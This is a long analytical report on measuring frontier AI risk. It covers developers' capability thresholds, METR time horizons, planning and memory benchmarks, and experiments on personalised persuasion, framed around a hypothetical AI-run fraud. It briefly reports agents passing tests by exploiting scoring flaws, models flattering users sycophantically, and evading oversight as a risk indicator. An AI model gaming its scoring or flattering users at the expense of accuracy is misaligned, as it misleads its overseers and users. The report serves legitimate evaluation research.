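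In these documents, online action mostly means hacking. Meta is the exception. It describes a threat scenario close to the worked example above, in which scams become much cheaper to run because choosing victims, messaging them, building trust and moving funds are automated. One ability it looks for is creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help. Meta gives a figure for its simple hacking challenges but none for scams, and it doesn't define the "significant financial loss" that would count as catastrophic. It intends to set a threshold for each bottleneck as it builds the tests.

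Anthropic's omission is deliberate. The company limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and points to its usage rules and its research on social effects for the rest. That choice is defensible, but a model could pass every check in the policy and still be able to run the fraud in the example, so anyone assessing that risk needs a threshold from another source.

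Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire comes closest to a ready-made indicator for personalisation. He proposes measuring how many people change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar spent, and comparing AI with the best existing methods, such as television advertising or canvassing. A test could have an AI learn about each volunteer in conversation and tailor its arguments to them. The same measure would work for fraud if it counted payments instead of votes. He mentions planning only in a list of further possibilities, alongside coordination and evading oversight.

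### Why thresholds change as models approach them

The usual complaints about company thresholds are that they are vague and that developers rewrite them when a model gets close. There is evidence for both. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. In April 2026, according to its change log, Meta changed its measure for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

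The developers have two kinds of reason, one of which concerns measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company admitted its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected. Karnofsky makes a related defence of early drafts, arguing that a company that waited for thorough research on every threshold could wait years while models kept improving.

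The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and speed limits across the industry.

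Trouble with measurement is a reason to change the indicator or clarify the definition, but not to do less once a model crosses the threshold. The competition argument may justify a weaker response, but a promise that lapses when rivals carry on gives the public much less assurance than the original one did. Meta's revision softened the consequences of a high-risk rating, but it also lowered the bar for that rating, from a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to one that would "substantially contribute" to it. More models should now reach the bar, so it would be unfair to call the revision simply a weakening.

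People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met, as they did over the same Anthropic threshold later in 2026. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Under the policy, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, double the rate is an 81-fold gain. In August Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this point, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures, against a threshold of 2, though most of the researchers involved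 at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), instead concluded from METR's public findings that the company had already met the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Counting expected doublings is a sensible precaution, since figures on past progress arrive late, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

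The number still let METR say how close the call was, which nobody could have done with "dramatic acceleration" alone. The policy is less definite about the response, tying security projects, closer monitoring of AI development and alignment tests to this threshold, but not an unconditional pause. Anthropic commits to delays in narrower circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. On 30 November it did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

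Both companies publish a log of changes, which lets readers see when a threshold is revised but doesn't stop a company from revising it for its own convenience. A stronger rule would require developers to judge any model already in testing against both the old and new thresholds, and to publish both results. In the fraud example, a developer could still raise the threshold from 40 hours to 80, but it would have to report that its current model had failed the 40-hour threshold it promised to use.

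## Testing multi-step planning

Most tests measure only some of the abilities that the agent in the fraud example needs to get through a 40-hour job. The agent has to make a plan, carry it out, and notice and recover when something goes wrong. It also has to choose what is worth doing. An agent booking a trip, for example, might have to judge whether a cheaper fare justifies a six-hour wait between flights.

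Puzzle tests mostly measure how well a model can make a plan. Researchers can measure execution separately by giving the model a finished plan. METR's time horizon combines planning, execution and recovery in a single number, because an agent that fails badly at any of them fails the task. Choosing what is worth doing is the hardest part to test, since people often disagree about the right answer.

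### Puzzles and itineraries

Blocksworld is a puzzle about moving blocks one at a time to form required stacks. AI researchers have used it for decades, partly because a program can check any plan by simulating it. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues made it central to their 2023 test set, *PlanBench*. On 600 puzzles with three to five blocks, GPT-4 produced a working plan about a third of the time. The team then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words while keeping the logic the same, and GPT-4 solved almost none. Renaming shouldn't matter to a system that works out the consequences of each move, so they took this as evidence that GPT-4 was mostly reproducing patterns from its training text.

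Reasoning models scored much higher. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved only about 24% of larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. When given puzzles with no solution, it recognised only 27% as impossible, and for more than half it wrote out a full plan that couldn't work. An agent with a bank card that failed in this way might keep paying for parts of a trip that can't be completed.

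A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Renaming still lowered the models' scores, though by less than in earlier studies. o1-preview had already solved nearly all of the original small puzzles, so a high Blocksworld score is now of little use in judging which of two leading models plans better.

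*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a job someone might give an agent. The agent receives a request with a budget and other requirements, looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a stored database, and writes an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it meets every stated requirement and several common-sense ones, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. GPT-4 passed 0.6% of the time, although it met more than 60% of the individual common-sense requirements. When GPT-4 was given all the necessary information and only had to plan, it still passed only 4.4% of the time. On this planning-only version, o1-preview passed about 10% of the time.

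Lee, Fischer and colleagues then raised the pass rate above 98% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025). The model drafted many itineraries, a program listed the faults in each, and the model revised and combined the better ones. So the early scores were low partly because the model had to get everything right without a checker. An agent booking a real trip can check dates and prices in much the same way, but it has no program to check whether the traveller will like the hotel.

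### Carrying out a plan someone else has made

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated execution from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake was a mistake in execution.

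Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the job went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model had in its record, the more new ones it made. Letting the model reason before answering largely solved this, but making it larger didn't. Reasoning also helped when a model had to do many steps within one answer. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while even large models that answered without reasoning completed only a few.

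This is a likely cause of the pattern in *Beyond pass@1*, where agents persisted in their errors. It also suggests that a scaffold could help without a better model, by checking the work at intervals and restarting the agent from a corrected record that omits the mistakes. However, adding numbers is very simple, and nothing unexpected happens. A model that can do a thousand additions has shown that it can sustain a long task, but arranging a trip also involves dealing with sold-out flights and unclear web pages.

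### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the five-step method.

1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours.
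2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, an expert usually estimates the length.
3. It chooses a scaffold that suits the model and makes about six separate attempts at each task, marking each as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for attempts in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
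4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the fall. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It also reduces the weight of tasks that resemble each other, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four.

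To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8. Then (*t* / *h*)^*b* must equal 1/4, which gives

*t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*)

For a model with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 0.8, that length is 8 × 0.177, or about 1.4 hours. The same curve gives the lengths for other success rates.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 90% | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 92 seconds |

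An "eight-hour model" could therefore be unsuitable for an unsupervised half-hour job if one failure in ten is too many. The bottom row is only a calculation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone who already knew the software might need much less time. The task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so a long horizon does require some ability to recover.

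### Does a constant failure rate fit GPT-5?

Toby Ord's constant-failure-rate model, which he later withdrew, predicts a different curve:

*P* = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, its 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR first put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 137 minutes, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. METR's own curve gave 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) recorded at the time in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

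The two models also give different predictions for long tasks. For a task of about nine hours, four times GPT-5's horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 6% chance of success. METR's curve, with the steepness that fits GPT-5's two horizons (*b* of about 0.81), gives 24%. A developer that assumed a constant failure rate would overestimate the agent on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones.

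One case can't settle the matter, partly because the shape of METR's curve widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A few strange failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

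Results on individual tasks are better evidence against a single constant rate. According to METR, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a 137-minute task were a separate coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

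Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, a complication Ruiqi Zhao raised about such data. An agent that has failed a job once will therefore often fail it again, and a developer would learn more from finding out which jobs fail than from an average over all of them.

### How precise the hours are

The horizons of the strongest models depend on the longest tasks, for which METR has the least data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the 228-task set in January 2026. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured on people, and the rest had estimated times. A month later, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, pointed out this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and did not take the specific number literally. If a fraud test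 gave an interval that wide, a developer couldn't tell whether the model was below the 12.6-hour alert line or well past the 40-hour threshold.

A single group of tasks can also greatly affect a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thought this happened because the model was very good at a handful of optimisation tasks in the public group. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not been trained on them.

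Errors in the human times can make horizons look too long or too short. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. It expects that the times for the longest tasks are mostly overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%. But METR times only successful attempts, so it leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

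The growth rate was much more robust in that analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all the tasks look too long raises every model's horizon without changing the trend. ErnestScribbler says METR could have distorted the trend by giving harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The same change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. For a developer that tests every six months, the shorter doubling time would lower the alert line for a 40-hour threshold from about 12.5 hours to 9.6. Using the shorter time would be sensible, since an alert that comes too early leads only to some extra testing.

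Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of human time mean equal gains in ability, as METR's curve assumes. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks held back from the analysis better than METR's did. It mostly changes the estimates for older models, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. It also makes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes harder to interpret, because a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way where the success curve is nearly flat.

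They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. This supports METR's ranking of models and its picture of steady progress. It gives less support to thresholds set in hours, because nobody knows whether the relationship between ability and hours continues beyond 30 hours, so a move from 40 hours to 80 could be a minor improvement or a very large one.

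The time humans take on a task can also be a poor predictor of models' success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian mention earlier work that found this for video-understanding tasks and for a broad range of paid work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline and tasks.

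### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. On 20 November it published an update with new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended.

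The length of tasks that models can finish has continued to grow exponentially when the answers can be checked. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and put 40 hours near the top of her likely range.

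The models did much worse where the work required judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the proposals and found none useful. In another, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told reporters he wasn't surprised. He welcomed the more creative tests and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

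Designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth finding out, a part of planning that earlier tests mostly left out. The significance of a score of zero depends on how often the same researchers would find a human colleague's proposal useful. Models probably score poorly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

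This gap makes some forecasts from the trend doubtful, because an agent that can do a week's programming might still choose the wrong program to write. The gap is little reassurance about misuse, since a fraudster has already chosen the aim and the kind of victim and needs the agent only for the work that follows. It matters more for risks in which no person directs the work, such as AI systems running a research programme by themselves.

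### Trials on real work

METR's critics object most strongly that its tasks are tidier than real work. METR largely agrees, saying that agents do worse on messier tasks, and do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of capabilities. This suggests that a lead on benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can take over a job without supervision, although a draft that an employee has to correct can still save time.

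Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a broader criticism by comparing METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. METR hadn't measured all the relevant models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also compared an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models of 1 September with internal figures that work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

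The difference is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. Naam is comparing an extrapolation with real work, and METR never claimed that its hours would carry over to real work. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or a file was missing. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received.

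Suppose a model has the eight-hour horizon from the worked example, and 15% of the jobs its users give it are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon therefore drops from 85 minutes to 15 minutes, although its ability has not changed. If 20% of the jobs were impossible, it would have to succeed on every possible one, so it would have no 80% horizon.

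Impossible jobs could therefore explain a good part of a 33-fold gap. They don't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. In the worked example, impossible jobs shorten the horizon by about the same factor however able the model is, so they don't change the doubling time. OpenAI's staff may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress, or ability on messy work may be growing more slowly. The second possibility would undermine any threshold that uses software horizons to predict when an agent will be able to do something else. Internal records that graded each job's difficulty could help to distinguish the two explanations.

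### The claims these tests can support

The evidence is good enough to say that leading agents in late 2026 can do some self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer about a week, and that the length of such tasks has been doubling every few months. Any use of these figures should include the success rate. If the curve has the shape in the worked example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about seven hours at 80%.

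A 40-hour time horizon on software tasks can't show that an agent has crossed the 40-hour fraud threshold. A fraud lasting weeks depends on how another person reacts, and no program can score each message as right or wrong. The agent might do much worse than on software, as agents tend to on messy work. It might also do better, because a victim may overlook a clumsy sentence, whereas one wrong line can break a program. Reaching the software horizon is still a reason for a developer to run the simulated frauds straight away.

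Claims about recovery need a separate test, because a time horizon doesn't show whether an agent made few mistakes or fixed many. Testers could run the same job twice and break something partway through the second run. In a simulated fraud, for example, they could close the agent's messaging account in the third week and record whether the agent notices, finds another way to reach the volunteer and keeps its story consistent. If the success rate barely falls, closing accounts would do little to stop a real fraud. If it falls from 50% to 10%, closing accounts is a defence worth paying for, at least until the next model is released.

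## Testing personalisation and its effect on people

In the simulated fraud, the agent also has to tailor what it writes to each volunteer. This takes two abilities, which researchers mostly test separately. The first is remembering or guessing facts about a person, and a program can score most tests of it. The second is using those facts to change what the person believes or does, which researchers can measure only by experimenting on people. Models are fairly good at remembering and guessing facts, but in the largest experiments so far, this has added little to their ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour.

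### How a system adapts to one person

A developer can put facts about the user in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this in a five-day trial of relationship advice at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you*. Participants answered a long survey about their lives, and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a description that the chatbot received in every session.

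A system with stored memory writes its own notes. For another group in the same trial, the software summarised each conversation and gave the chatbot the accumulated summaries the next day. When the notes get longer, the system also has to search them for relevant parts, a step called retrieval. So when an assistant fails to follow a preference, the system may never have noted it, the search may have missed it, or the model may not have used it.

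In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models further training on conversations that came with each participant's age, politics and other details. They also trained a second model to choose which of at least a dozen draft replies was most likely to persuade a given participant.

A model can also infer facts about people from what they write. A question about school places, for example, suggests that the person has children. Switching off stored memory doesn't prevent this, because the model can still make inferences within a single conversation. It can also infer facts about strangers, who have no settings to change.

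### Remembering facts and preferences

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests long-term memory by scattering facts across many chat sessions and asking about them later. It covers five abilities: finding a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about dates, keeping up with changes, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. For example, if a user says in March that they live in Leeds and in June that they have moved to Bristol, an assistant later asked to find a dentist should look in Bristol.

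*Beyond Recall* (2026) says that by May 2026, developers of memory systems were reporting scores of 68% to 85% on this test. That is good enough for conversation but risky for an agent that acts without checking. If a booking depends on three remembered facts, and the system has an independent 85% chance of recalling each one, it gets all three right about 61% of the time. *Beyond Recall* also objects that every answer in the test is something the user said. A system can therefore score well without understanding how that person thinks.

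The PersonaMem tests go further towards that. The first version, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), has about 6,000 questions about 20 invented people whose preferences change as things happen to them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) focuses on preferences that users imply without stating. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 artificial users from an earlier Meta dataset, which blends real people's social-media activity so that nobody can trace it to a real person. The 200 users have more than a million events between them, and each user's history is about 400,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The agent has to work out what the user likes, reorder a feed, and decide when to offer help unasked.

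The third version also tests restraint. An assistant can fail by mentioning someone's hobby too often, revealing a sensitive guess, or bringing personal details into a request that doesn't need them. Jiang and colleagues found that current agents completed only a limited part of the test and had the most trouble with reordering feeds and offering help. Adding a memory module made agents more efficient, but it made some models over-personalise more and others less. GPT-5.5 wrote the users' personalities from the raw events, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-5.5 about what those events imply.

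Two older tests deal with preferences more narrowly. *PersonaMem-v2* describes LaMP as seven classification and writing tasks, such as tagging films or composing headlines to suit a particular user. PrefEval checks whether a chatbot follows preferences that came up earlier in a conversation, but the preferences never change. The long-memory tests matter more than either for the fraud example, because the agent has to keep its story consistent for weeks.

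### Guessing what people haven't said

In the usual test of inference, a model reads Reddit comments by one author and guesses an attribute of that author. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints a version of the prompt, in which the model must reason through the evidence and then give its three best guesses. The method comes from Staab and colleagues, who tried it in 2024 on 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight attributes. According to *SPARC* (2026), they showed that models could infer personal information without having memorised the text in training.

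Staab and colleagues didn't publish the profiles because they were too sensitive. Other researchers have since made a public substitute of over 7,800 comments written by language-model agents playing invented people, and checked conclusions drawn from it against real data. Inferring personal traits from comments doesn't require a large model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that simple statistical classifiers could often predict a commenter's gender, country or personality type better than a naive guess, though their performance varied by forum and trait.

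Scores on such tests mean little unless they are compared with that naive guess. If 70% of a forum's users are men, a program that always answers "male" is right 70% of the time without inferring anything. Allowing three guesses also makes the test trivial for an attribute with two or three possible values, though it is still hard for someone's home town.

A wrong guess may also matter more in some uses than in others. A doctor's assistant that wrongly infers a pregnancy could do serious harm. A fraudster who approaches thousands of people can accept many wrong guesses, as long as the right ones bring in more money than the wrong ones lose.

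### Whether personal details help a model to persuade

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on personalised persuasion, described in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They held 600 ten-minute debates with 900 people, on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

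GPT-4 with the personal details was the most persuasive opponent. It raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no details. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance of agreeing more into a 64% chance. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

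The 81.2% figure reflects the combined effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and adding personal details. Measuring the effect of the details alone requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still treated the figure as the effect of personalisation in October 2026, and cited it as a reason to personalise all its own persuasive messages.

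The original paper reported that this difference was significant too. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in September after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. Personalisation may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it.

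In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored messages with generic ones. They had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by an average of 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved it by 3.12 points. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference. On sanctions against China, the generic message did significantly better, moving opinion by 11.94 points compared with 7.29 for the tailored messages.

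In the largest study, published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about five times as much, raising the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The methods that made models most persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

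*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

Experiments in 2026 have produced mixed results on whether personalisation makes an assistant more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, in some cases with explanations based on the participant's job or hobbies. The neutral assistant, which did not tailor its explanations, was the most persuasive. Tailoring or a warm tone alone made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them brought it back to about the same level as the neutral one.

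Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals on 658 people and then on another 642. Each person could give away a ten-cent bonus. Tailoring the appeals to age, gender, politics and religion made no significant difference to donations in the first experiment. In the second, people gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after a tailored appeal and 11.1% after a generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The model-written appeals were the same in both experiments, so better tailoring by the model can't explain the change. In both experiments, appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than appeals tailored to the reader.

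The clearest positive result comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), in which 240 people ranked three similar shares, discussed them with an AI that favoured a preset ranking, and ranked them again. With the evidence and recommendation held constant, 59.2% changed their ranking when the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Matching the AI's conversational style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

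### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Personal information | Form | Effect compared with untailored AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six survey answers | Ten-minute debate | Odds of agreement up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine facts | One message | 1.37 points lower, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | Conversation | 0.43 points higher |
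| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies | Conversation | Less persuasive, unless also warm |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religion | One short post | No gain, then 2.6% more of the bonus |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics and values | Conversation | Odds of moving towards the AI's ranking doubled |

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest. When the comparison is with GPT-4 alone, the 81.2% falls to 48.7%, and the uncertainty range around that figure includes a small gain or none. Results comparing models with people also vary depending on which people are used. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or people are more persuasive overall.

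The choice of control group can create an apparent effect. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation at first seemed to be the most effective strategy. All participants in the first three experiments had received personalised answers. When a fourth experiment included people who hadn't, there was no significant difference.

Conversation makes AI more persuasive in general, but it probably isn't the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a single message did, but personalisation added little even in conversations.

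The kind of information may matter more. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to someone's demographics won't work if the person doesn't care about those traits, and that personality or moral values are better. Hackenburg and Margetts similarly suggest that, in their study, GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype of the group and put the reader off. Rahman and colleagues used values, in a decision where a person's circumstances could reasonably affect the answer. For example, someone close to retirement has a reason to care about risk, while being 60 isn't much of a reason to support sanctions on China.

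How openly the system tailors its message could matter too. The assistant in the flood-barrier experiment announced that it was tailoring its explanations to the participant's background, then used analogies from their work, which may have seemed laboured. Rahman and colleagues' AI changed what it emphasised, which is closer to what a good salesperson does.

The topic also limits what any message can achieve. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, nearly everyone already supported renewable energy, and none of the messages on that issue had much effect. Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect on topics where people held strong views, although the estimate was still large and based on fewer debates.

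A gain like the one in the *Science* study, about 5% of the effect of the basic prompt, would hardly matter to the fraudster in the earlier example. If tailoring raised the success rate by the same proportion, from 0.5% to about 0.53%, the average take per target would rise from $2.50 to $2.63. Saving the labour of studying each target would be worth much more. But experiments on political opinions are a poor guide to fraud. A message that names the victim's bank or daughter works by seeming genuine, and none of these experiments tested that.

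### Memory, flattery and attachment

Tests of a single conversation may also miss some of the influence an assistant has. An assistant that remembers its user, and that its developer has trained to win approval, could gradually influence that user by agreeing with them for months. Each answer might be harmless, and the assistant might never argue for anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

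Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 users to test how context affects sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or balance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile of the user, its agreement sycophancy rose by 45%. Some models also became more agreeable when given artificial context unrelated to the user, so part of the increase may come from having a long history in the prompt, whoever it describes. The models became more likely to reflect a user's viewpoint only when they could infer it accurately.

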